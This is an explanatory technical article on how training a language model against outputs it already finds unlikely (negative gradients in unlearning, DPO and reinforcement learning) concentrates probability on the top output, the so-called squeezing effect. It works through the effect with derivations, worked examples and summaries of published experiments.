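# Unwanted effects of training a language model against outputs it already finds unlikely

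## What a negative gradient is and when it is used

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and training changes those probabilities. Most training uses examples of text that the developers want and makes the model slightly more likely to produce them. Several common methods also make the model less likely to produce text that the developers do not want, such as a leaked phone number, an insulting reply or a wrong answer to a sum. Because probabilities must add up to one, lowering the probability of one text raises the probability of others, and the update does not specify which. If the unwanted text was already very unlikely, most of the gain can go to whatever the model was already most likely to write, and texts that the developers did not mean to affect can also lose probability.

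### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, put the vocabulary of a common model at more than 50,000 tokens. At each position in a text the model computes one score per token, the token's logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

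$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $p_v$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Lowering the last logit to −1 changes the probabilities to 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the other two tokens become more likely even though their logits did not change. A real training step changes all the logits at once, and most of the unwanted effects come from the changes to the other logits.

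A whole response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $n$ is its length in tokens, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token, and $y_{<i}$ is everything before that token. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities the model computes with them. A product of many small numbers quickly becomes too small to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

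Whole responses have very low log-probabilities. In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the average log-probability of the answers a model was learning to imitate rose from about −130 to about −90. A log-probability of −90 is a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁹, even though the model had already trained on those answers several times. Calling a response "unlikely" therefore means little if it refers only to the response's total probability. The useful comparison is between the probability of each token and the probabilities of the other tokens that could have appeared in its place.

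### A gradient step and its reverse

Training scores the model on an example with a number, the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. One gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

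where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ its gradient, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. It reaches zero when the model gives the answer probability one, so a step that lowers the loss raises the log-probability of the answer.

A training step on one example also affects the model's other predictions, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike, but hardly affects digits that look different. Resemblance between outputs is therefore one way that training can change predictions the trainer did not target. The requirement that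 probabilities sum to one is another, and the two are easy to confuse when a probability falls unexpectedly.

A negative gradient is a training update that lowers the log-probability of a given output, called the target output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this negative learning in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, and note that related methods existed in image and text classification before they were applied to large language models.

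Reversing the sign changes ordinary training in two ways. First, the loss no longer has a lower bound. When training raises the probability of an answer, the loss cannot fall below zero because the probability cannot exceed one. When training lowers the probability, its logarithm has no lower limit, so pushing further always reduces the loss. Second, the objective doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Any distribution that makes the target output rarer counts as an improvement, even if the model now writes something worse. Wang and colleagues give both differences as reasons why theory has had less to offer on negative updates than on positive ones.

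### Where training uses negative gradients

The plainest use is in unlearning, the attempt to remove private data, dangerous knowledge or copyrighted text from a finished model without training a new one from scratch. The trainer collects the examples to remove in a forget set, $D_f$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

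where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the examples in the set. This is the supervised loss with its minus sign taken away. Minimising it amounts to climbing the ordinary loss, hence the name gradient ascent. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) credits the method to Jang and colleagues in 2023 and Yao and colleagues in 2024. Trainers often add an ordinary supervised loss on a retain set, a collection of examples whose behaviour the model must keep, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets its importance against forgetting. It is tempting to think of the ascent steps as undoing the original training. They don't, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, stress in their survey: the steps start from the finished model and take it somewhere new.

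Preference training uses a negative gradient for half of every example. Its data consist of prompts with two responses each, a preferred one $y^+$ and a dispreferred one $y^-$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method of that name (DPO) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings. DPO works on the pairs directly. For each response it uses the change in log-probability since DPO began,

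$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y^+) - \rho(y^-)]\big)\Big]$$

and $D$ is the set of pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ comes from the reinforcement-learning objective behind DPO, where a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference.

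The gradient of this loss shows the two halves separately:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w \,\big(\nabla_\theta\, \rho(y^+) - \nabla_\theta\, \rho(y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of $\rho$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. In a descent step, the first term pushes the probability of the preferred response up, and the second pushes the probability of the dispreferred one down. The weight $w$ equals $\sigma$ of the same difference with its sign reversed. It starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to separate the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight, so it was clear from the start that the updates needed some limit.

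The weight limits the push only once the gap is wide, and nothing in the loss constrains either probability on its own. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the dispreferred response by 60 and that of the preferred response by 20. The number inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (−20 + 60) = 4, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.02. The loss is now close to its minimum of 0, but the preferred response is almost 500 million times less likely than it was before training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero is enough to optimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred one.

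The probability a model gives to the two responses depends largely on where they come from. On-policy responses are sampled from the model in training, while off-policy responses come from people, another model or an older version of the same model. The original DPO recipe samples its pairs from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, which usually contain responses written by people or other models. A model tends to give its own samples fairly high probability because it produced them. Ren and Sutherland argue that the model is likely to give low probability to both responses in an off-policy pair, so the negative gradient often acts on a response the model would hardly have written anyway.

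In reinforcement learning, negative gradients come from the model's own mistakes. The model writes answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The update multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by this advantage. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) explains that a negative advantage makes the step lower the probability of the sampled tokens. Widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) work this way. Because their samples are on-policy or close to it, most penalised tokens were already reasonably likely, though random sampling occasionally picks a rare one.

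### Two meanings of "uncertain"

People sometimes describe the risky case as training against outputs about which the model is uncertain. This can mean either that a particular output has a low probability or that the whole distribution is flat, which are close to opposite situations. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris" and almost none on "banana", so "banana" is unlikely even though the model has little uncertainty. After "The first lottery ball drawn was number", the model spreads its probability about evenly over the possible numbers.

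The effect of pushing down an unlikely output, the target, depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the target's probability. In a perfectly flat distribution over 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of 0.00002, and the probability taken from the target spreads evenly over the others. In a small simulation by Ren and Sutherland, the target started at a similar probability, roughly 0.00001, but it was at the bottom of a peaked distribution, where a few outputs hold most of the probability. Pushing down an unlikely target in a peaked distribution also lowers the probability of most other outputs, and the probability gathers on the most probable output other than the target. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect.

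The problem arises when training pushes down an unlikely output in a peaked distribution, which happens routinely in fine-tuning. Pretraining has already concentrated probability on a few plausible tokens at most positions, and supervised fine-tuning tends to concentrate it further. The harm depends on which output is most probable. If it is a correct answer such as "Paris", little is lost. But the most probable tokens at each position may not form a good response together, and training against an off-policy answer still makes those tokens more probable.

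Negative gradients are not harmful in general. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats them as fundamental to preference learning and says the problem arises once the dispreferred response is already extremely improbable. Pushing the response down further then teaches the model very little about the preference but continues to redistribute probability. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), similarly attributes the squeezing effect to gradient ascent "improperly applied".

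### How the question arose

In 2024 several groups reported that DPO was lowering the probability of preferred responses, which it was supposed to favour. *MaPPO* (2025) credits Pal and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues with showing, by analysis and by experiment, that the average DPO gradient often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the dispreferred response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reported the same effect in *From r to Q*, where they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO lowered the probability of both responses while the gap between them widened, a pattern now called likelihood displacement. When they skipped the supervised stage, the average showed little trend and the preferred responses stayed above their starting level.

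Rafailov and colleagues explain why preferred responses become less likely by averaging the change in log-probability during training over many responses sampled from the reference model. This average equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference model and the trained one, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses. Trainers commonly build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so these are the kind of text whose log-probability has to fall. The argument is sound, but it gives only the direction of the average change. They wrote that the probability goes to "extrapolated responses", but did not say what these were.

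Ren and Sutherland, at the University of British Columbia, tracked a wider range of responses during DPO, including rewordings of both answers, and found that none ended up more probable. They proposed the squeezing effect to explain where the probability lost by these responses had gone. Their paper was one of three Outstanding Papers among 3,704 accepted submissions at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), according to UBC Computer Science's *Outstanding Paper ICLR 2025* (2025).

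Their derivation covers a single step with a negative gradient acting alone. They left its interaction with the gradient that makes the preferred response more likely to later work. Wang and colleagues accept the account for one update and for training that uses only negative examples. But they think it can mislead as a description of a whole DPO or PPO run, because the positive half of the objective acts on the same parameters and the model keeps changing during training.

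## The calculation for one step against one output

One training step against one token, at one position in a text, is simple enough to calculate exactly. Let the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary have logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_V$, and suppose training lowers the log-probability of one of them, the target $y$. The softmax formula gives

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_{u} e^{z_u}$$

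The derivative of this expression is $1 - p_y$ for the target's own logit and $-p_i$ for any other logit $z_i$. A negative gradient moves every logit against its derivative. If $s$ is the size of the step, the changes are

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

When the target is unlikely, $1 - p_y$ is close to one, so the step lowers the target's logit by almost $s$. The push gets stronger as the target gets rarer. In ordinary training, a step that raises the log-probability of $y$ uses the same expressions with the signs reversed, so its push on $y$ shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches one.

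The other logits rise by a total of $s(1 - p_y)$, the same amount by which the target's logit falls. Each rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the logit of the most likely of these tokens rises most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* derives the same ordering for wrong answers in reinforcement learning.

Training changes parameters, of course, and the logits only follow. Ren and Sutherland connect the two with a simplified model, a multi-class logistic regression. A frozen network turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$, and one layer of trainable weights turns those features into logits. In this model a gradient step on the weights changes the logits by exactly the amounts above, with

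$$s = |\eta|\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared features. At the same learning rate, an input with larger features gets a larger step.

A step against one token can strengthen another. Ren explains this with two logits, −10 for the target and 10 for its rival. The target's probability is $e^{-10}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Lowering the target's logit by 1 divides the numerator by about 2.7. Raising the rival's logit by 1 multiplies the denominator by nearly as much, so it lowers the target's probability almost as effectively. Raising the logit of a token that contributes little to the sum would have almost no effect. A gradient step moves in the direction that lowers the target's log-probability fastest, so among the other logits it always raises the largest one most.

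### An example with four outputs

Take four outputs with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and push down the last one with $s = 1$. The logits change by +0.90, +0.06, +0.03 and −0.99. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e$ to the power of its logit change, divided by the sum of all these products:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{\Delta z_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j}}$$

The products are 2.2136, 0.0637, 0.0309 and 0.0037, and their sum is 2.3120. The new probabilities are therefore about 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002.

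The target started with a probability of only 0.010 and lost 0.008 of it, while the top output gained 0.057. The remaining 0.049, about 85% of the gain, came from the two bystanders, the middle outputs that are neither the target nor the top output. Their logits rose slightly, but each lost more than half its probability because the top output's logit rose much more.

Deleting the target would have had a much milder effect. If the 0.01 output is removed and the other three keep their proportions, the probability of the top output rises only to 0.909, and the other two rise slightly as well. The table compares this with steps of the same size against other targets.

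| Change | Output at 0.90 | Output at 0.06 | Output at 0.03 | Output at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push down the 0.01 output | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Push down the 0.06 output | 0.972 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Push down the 0.90 output | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| Delete the 0.01 output and rescale | 0.909 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0 |

When the step pushes down the 0.90 output, that output loses a little probability and all three alternatives gain, which is roughly the intended effect. The push on its logit is only 0.10, because $1 - p_y$ is small for a likely target. A step of the same nominal size therefore pushes far less on the output the model usually produces than on the one it almost never produces.

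In a flat distribution, the probability the target loses is divided equally among the other outputs. With four outputs at 0.25 each, the same step lowers the target to 0.109 and raises each of the others to 0.297.

Repeating the step concentrates probability further on the top output. After two more steps against the 0.01 output, with the logit changes recalculated each time, the probabilities are about 0.994, 0.004, 0.002 and 0.00003. The first step had already removed most of the target's probability, so nearly all of the probability that moves in the later steps goes from the other two outputs to the top one. The effect also occurs when the target starts with negligible probability. If the target starts at one in a billion and the second output at 0.07, a single step still raises the top output from 0.90 to 0.954.

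### Guarantees and trends

For every distribution, the target loses probability and the top output gains it. The denominator in the formula for $p_i'$ is the average of the factors $e^{\Delta z_j}$, weighted by the old probabilities. An output gains probability if its factor is above this average and loses probability if it is below. The target has the smallest factor and the top output has the largest. Ren and Sutherland prove both results by writing out the ratio of each new probability to the old one.

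The paper's summary says the lost probability is guaranteed to be "largely" squeezed into the top output, but the proof shows only that the top output's probability rises. The stronger claim is false for a flat distribution, as the paper's own analysis of that case implies. With 50 equally likely outputs, each of the 49 others receives about 2% of the probability the target loses.

The squeezing effect proper, in which some outputs other than the target also lose probability, is a tendency that depends on the circumstances. Ren and Sutherland find that likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the target is less likely, and a larger learning rate or larger features amplify all of these effects. They argue for these trends case by case and say that some are not guaranteed.

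For small steps, one formula covers most of these trends. Expanding the expression for $p_i'$ gives, for every output except the target,

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\,(p_i + p_y - C), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2$$

The quantity $C$ is the chance that two independent samples from the distribution agree. It is $1/V$ when the distribution is flat and close to 1 when it is very peaked. An output becomes more likely only if its probability exceeds $C - p_y$. This threshold is higher when the distribution is peaked or the target is unlikely.

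In the four-output example, $C$ is 0.8146. When the target is the 0.01 output, the threshold is about 0.805, so only the top output is above it and gains probability. When the target is the 0.90 output, the threshold is negative, and in a flat distribution it is exactly zero. In both of these cases, every output other than the target gains.

Larger steps raise the threshold further. In the example, it rises from 0.805 for a tiny step to 0.838 at $s = 1$ and 0.857 at $s = 2$. The bystanders' contribution to the top output's gain also grows, from 79% to 85% to 88%. Small steps weaken the effect but do not remove it.

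Ren and Sutherland's claim that the top output increases more when the target is less likely holds when comparing a push on a peak with a push on an output in the tail, but it fails for two targets that are both fairly unlikely. Pushing down the 0.06 output raises the top output to 0.972, which is further than pushing down the 0.01 output raises it, because the 0.06 output has more probability to lose. But only 31% of that gain comes from bystanders, compared with 85% when the target is the 0.01 output. A less likely target reliably increases the share of the top output's gain that comes from bystanders.

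### Simulations with 50 and 1,000 classes

Ren and Sutherland also ran their logistic regression numerically, with 50 classes representing tokens, five random features and a learning rate of 0.5 for steps in either direction. As a baseline, they took a positive step on class 21, which raised its probability and lowered that of every other class. They found the same pattern under many different settings.

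They then reversed the sign. In the first negative test, every class started with a probability near 0.02, and pushing down class 42 spread its probability evenly over the others. In the second, classes 5 to 11 held most of the probability, and they pushed down class 11, the most likely. Its probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, which were already likely, and the rest hardly changed. They regard this as a fair picture of on-policy training.

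The third test used the same weights and the same step as the second, but the target was class 42 again, which now started at a probability of roughly 0.00001. Class 11 rose sharply, and every other class fell, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which had gained in the second test. This is the cleanest comparison of the four because only the target differed from the previous test.

The same pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes. Ren and Sutherland suggest that language models, with their much larger vocabularies, should therefore show a noticeable effect even at small learning rates. The simulation supports this only weakly because, as they acknowledge, the features may have been larger in the 1,000-class run, which would also make the effective step larger. In the logit formulas, moreover, the number of classes matters only through the shape of the distribution.

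The steps in these simulations are also large. If the five features have a typical size of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 gives $s = 2.5$, so one step can change a logit by more than 2. Large steps make the pattern easier to see, but the simulations can't be used to estimate how much one step changes a real model.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* repeats these cases, also with 50 and 1,000 classes, and reports the same redistribution. However, its numbers for the unlikely target look quite different. The largest change in any probability was about 0.000003, and the paper describes the update as effectively frozen. The two results are compatible if the top class already held almost all the probability, because it could then gain very little even if the step divided every bystander's probability by a large factor. This damage shows up in log-probabilities, but measuring the change in plain probability can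 miss it.

### Adding a positive push

The calculation so far simplifies real training in several ways. It holds the features $\phi(x)$ fixed, but fine-tuning a language model usually changes the layers that produce them, and a step on one input then affects other inputs according to how similarly the model represents them. It covers the prediction of a single label, but a response has many tokens, each with its own distribution. It also leaves out any training that directly raises an output's probability.

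The missing positive push makes the largest difference to the arithmetic. Suppose a single update pushes $y^-$ down and $y^+$ up by the same $s$, at the same position and after the same text. The positive push lowers every other logit by $s\,p_i$, which is exactly the amount by which the negative push raises it. Adding the two gives

$$\Delta z_{y^+} = +s, \qquad \Delta z_{y^-} = -s, \qquad \Delta z_i = 0 \ \text{ for all others}$$

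The top output no longer gets an extra boost. In the four-output example, pushing the 0.01 output down and the 0.06 output up gives probabilities of about 0.821, 0.149, 0.027 and 0.003. The top output loses probability, and the 0.03 output, which is not pushed either way, changes only because the probabilities must sum to one.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites this cancellation as an objection to the idea that the squeezing effect fully explains likelihood displacement in preference training. The paper instead examines how the model's internal representations of the two responses change. The objection is correct for a pair of single tokens after the same prompt, and Ren and Sutherland accept it.

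The cancellation is only partial for longer responses. Ren gives the example of a preferred answer beginning "I think" and a dispreferred one beginning "I don't believe". Both start with the same token, so the two pushes on it cancel completely. The text before the second token is also the same, so the extra boost to the other logits cancels there, as in the formula above. From the third token on, the model predicts from different texts, which have different features. A positive push after one text undoes a negative push after another only to the extent that their features overlap, and the overlap tends to shrink as the answers diverge.

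Ren tested whether squeezing can accumulate, using a model with 16 tokens and fixed random features that predicts each token from the previous one alone. The training data were positive and negative sequences of equal length, with tokens drawn uniformly at random, and the positive and negative pushes had the same strength. Training on both kinds of sequence made the predicted distributions noticeably more peaked, although the token that gained the most probability could change during training. Training on positive sequences alone made the distributions flatter. Ren attributes this difference to positive pushes raising the probability of many different tokens, while negative pushes repeatedly move probability to the same few.

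The experiment shows that equal and opposite pushes can change a distribution's shape, but it is less clear that squeezing is responsible. The random sequences contain every token about equally often, so any successful training on the positive ones would flatten the predictions. And a long run of random pushes up and down makes logits drift apart by chance, which also makes a distribution more peaked. Real preference pairs are not random, so the test is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

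### Losses whose push fades

The push on unlikely targets is undiminished because the loss penalises $\log p_y$. An older method, the unlikelihood loss, penalises $-\log(1 - p_y)$ instead. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop language models repeating themselves. When the paper's baseline model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. The new loss penalised tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, except the correct next token, which the model was still trained to predict. A second version penalised repeated phrases in the model's own continuations and substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates.

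The derivatives of the unlikelihood loss give these logit changes:

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,p_y, \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,\frac{p_y\,p_i}{1 - p_y} \quad (i \neq y)$$

The push on the target is now proportional to its probability, so it becomes very small for unlikely targets. With $s = 1$, a step against the 0.01 output in the example lowers it only to 0.0098 and raises the top output from 0.900 to 0.901. A step against the 0.90 output lowers it to 0.705, compared with 0.886 under the ordinary negative gradient. This suited the original purpose of reducing repetition, since a model gives high probability to tokens it keeps repeating. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) still describes the method as a remedy for repetition and for overused common words.

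Other penalties also weaken as the target becomes less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the logit changes for a penalty on the probability $p_y$, which pushes the target's logit down by $p_y(1 - p_y)$. Some reinforcement-learning objectives divide $p_y$ by the probability the token had when the model sampled it. While the current and sampling probabilities are still equal, this division cancels the factor $p_y$ and leaves a push of $1 - p_y$.

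*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) passes its penalty through a logistic function, so the push fades as the token's probability nears 0 or 1. The paper presents this fading as protection for tokens with probabilities above 0.9, most of which it considers routine parts of the syntax. It puts the strongest push at a probability of about 0.6, but the formula gives exactly two-thirds. The table shows the size of each push on the target's logit, with every scaling constant set to one.

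| Penalty | Push on the target's logit | At $p_y = 0.01$ | At $p_y = 0.50$ | At $p_y = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_y$ | $1 - p_y$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $p_y$ | $p_y(1 - p_y)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| $-\log(1 - p_y)$ (unlikelihood) | $p_y$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| *Negative Self-Distillation* | $p_y(1 - p_y)/(2 - p_y)^2$ | 0.0025 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

All four penalties move the logits in the same direction, because each depends only on the target's probability and so has the derivatives of $\log p_y$ multiplied by a single number. The most likely alternative still gains most, and the threshold $C - p_y$ for small steps stays the same. If small unlikelihood steps continued until the 0.01 output reached 0.0016, the bystanders would lose about as much as they do under small steps against $\log p_y$. That would take a few hundred steps of size 1, whereas the ordinary negative gradient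 takes one. The unlikelihood loss protects the bystanders because its steps become very small once the target is rare, so a trainer who raises the learning rate to keep the target falling loses that protection.

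## Theory of why similar answers move together

A training step that lowers the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of other answers, especially those the model represents similarly. A preferred response can therefore lose probability because it resembles the response that training pushes down, even if neither is unlikely. A calculation limited to one output's probabilities at a single position leaves out this effect.

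### Three factors in one training step

Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a step into three factors. Suppose the model trains on a token $y_u$ after a text $x_u$, and the question is how its predictions change after another text $x_o$. For small steps,

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The rightmost factor, the loss term $G$, gives how fast the loss rises with each next-token logit after $x_u$. In ordinary training, $G$ equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the trained token and 0 for every other token. A negative gradient reverses the sign of $G$.

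The similarity term $K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, carries these changes over to the other text. It is a matrix with one row and one column per token. The entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the gradient of token $i$'s logit after $x_o$ and the gradient of token $j$'s logit after $x_u$, both with respect to all the parameters. This entry is large and positive if the two logits depend on the parameters in similar ways, in which case a step that raises one also raises the other.

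The softmax term $A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It takes the average logit change over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and subtracts it from each logit's change. In his thesis, Ren calls the three factors the prediction gap ($G$), similarity ($K$) and normalization ($A$).

The earlier one-output formulas are the special case with frozen features and a single text. There, $K$ has $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each logit's change depends only on the gradient with respect to that logit. If the two texts differ, the diagonal entries become the dot product $\phi(x_o) \cdot \phi(x_u)$. A training step that lowers the logit of "banana" after one question then also lowers it after any other question whose features have a positive dot product with the first question's features.

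The effect of training on a whole response is the sum of the effects of its tokens. In supervised training and DPO, each token is predicted from the prompt and the earlier tokens of the training response, even if the model wouldn't have written them. Ren and Sutherland rely on this, and say their framework doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO unless the implementation works the same way.

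### How stable the similarities are

The formula describes one step, but $K$ depends on the parameters, so it changes during training. To reason about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays roughly stable. This assumption is weaker than the common theoretical one that $K$ itself hardly changes, which they think may be too strong for fine-tuning.

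They tested the assumption directly on their digit classifier by computing $K$ for 200 images over 1,000 passes through the training data. $K$ changed erratically for about the first 30 passes. After that, its overall size still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable.

The same computation is too large for a language model, because each logit's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. The researchers instead tracked a lower bound on the size of $K$, calculated by dividing the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors. For twelve kinds of response, this bound was relatively stable in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This is weaker evidence than the digit test, because the size of $K$ can change while its lower bound stays flat.

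These measurements also show that two answers can be similar to the model even when their meanings differ. Training on an answer that ChatGPT had reworded affected other ChatGPT-written answers more than it affected the original answer. The model treated all the ChatGPT text as alike, even when the meanings were quite different.

### When the preferred token loses probability

DPO applies two pushes at once. For one token from each response, let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be the texts before the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The effect on another text is

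$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\,\big[K(x_o, x^+)\,G^+ - K(x_o, x^-)\,G^-\big]$$

If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are identical, the two copies of $K$ are equal and the predicted probabilities in $G^+$ and $G^-$ cancel, as in the earlier single-position calculation. Ren and Sutherland accept this but say the squeezing effect still dominates when the two texts are dissimilar.

The cancellation leaves an upward push on the preferred token and a downward push on the dispreferred one, both still multiplied by $K$. If $K$ is diagonal, no other logit moves. In a real network, $K$ is not diagonal because training also changes the features, so the logits of tokens that depend on the features in similar ways move together.

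In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University work out what follows. They start from a condition that holds for any network trained on one pair in very small steps. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) = c\,\big(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big), \qquad c > 0$$

The preferred response loses probability whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ exceeds $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$, because pushing down the dispreferred response then lowers the preferred one by more than the direct push raises it. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response with weight $\lambda$ raises that threshold by $\lambda \lVert g^+ \rVert^2$, so a large enough weight prevents the fall.

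Further analysis of $g^+$ and $g^-$ uses a simplified network. At its last layer, a language model has a hidden vector $h$ for the text so far (the features in the earlier calculation) and an output vector $W_v$ for each token $v$. The token's logit is the dot product $W_v \cdot h$. The simplification, known as the unconstrained features model, treats the hidden vectors as parameters that training can adjust freely, one for each possible text. In a real network, the lower layers compute all the hidden vectors, so changing one also changes others.

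Consider a pair of single tokens after the same prompt. A step of size $\epsilon$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. It also moves the preferred token's output vector towards $h$ and the dispreferred token's away from it. To first order, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_{y^+} = \epsilon\big[W_{y^+} \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) + \lVert h \rVert^2\big]$$

$$\Delta z_{y^-} = \epsilon\big[W_{y^-} \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) - \lVert h \rVert^2\big]$$

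$$\Delta z_v = \epsilon\, W_v \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The preferred token can lose probability for two reasons. First, if its output vector aligns closely with the dispreferred token's, the product $W_{y^+} \cdot W_{y^-}$ is large, and the preferred token's logit rises little or even falls. Second, if other likely tokens have output vectors that align with the difference $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, their logits rise, which can lower the preferred token's probability because softmax normalizes over all tokens.

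Outside the pair, the tokens best aligned with this difference gain the most log-probability. They need not resemble the preferred token, because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share and can leave a difference that points mainly in a direction largely unrelated to the preferred token. Earlier research cited in *Unintentional Unalignment* found that directions among output vectors often correspond to meanings, so the difference between two words with similar meanings can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

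### An illustration with No, Never and Yes

This example uses invented two-dimensional vectors to show the mechanism. The first coordinate represents how negative a word is, and the second how well it serves as a plain answer to a yes-or-no question. Let the output vectors be No = (4, 2), Never = (6, 0) and Yes = (−4, 2), and let the hidden vector be (0.1, 1). The logits are then 2.4 for No, 0.6 for Never and 1.6 for Yes.

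Suppose we train the model to make No more likely relative to Never. Subtracting Never's vector from No's gives (−2, 2), which points towards words, such as Yes, that are less negative and more suitable as plain answers. Its dot products are −4 with No, −12 with Never and +12 with Yes, so moving the hidden vector in this direction lowers the logits of both No and Never and raises that of Yes. The table shows one step with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

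| Training step | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Prefer No over Never | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Prefer No over Never, hidden vector frozen | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Prefer No over Yes | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The step lowers the loss by making "No" 10 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times. But it also makes "No" less likely than before, and "Yes", which was not in the training pair, is now almost as likely as "No".

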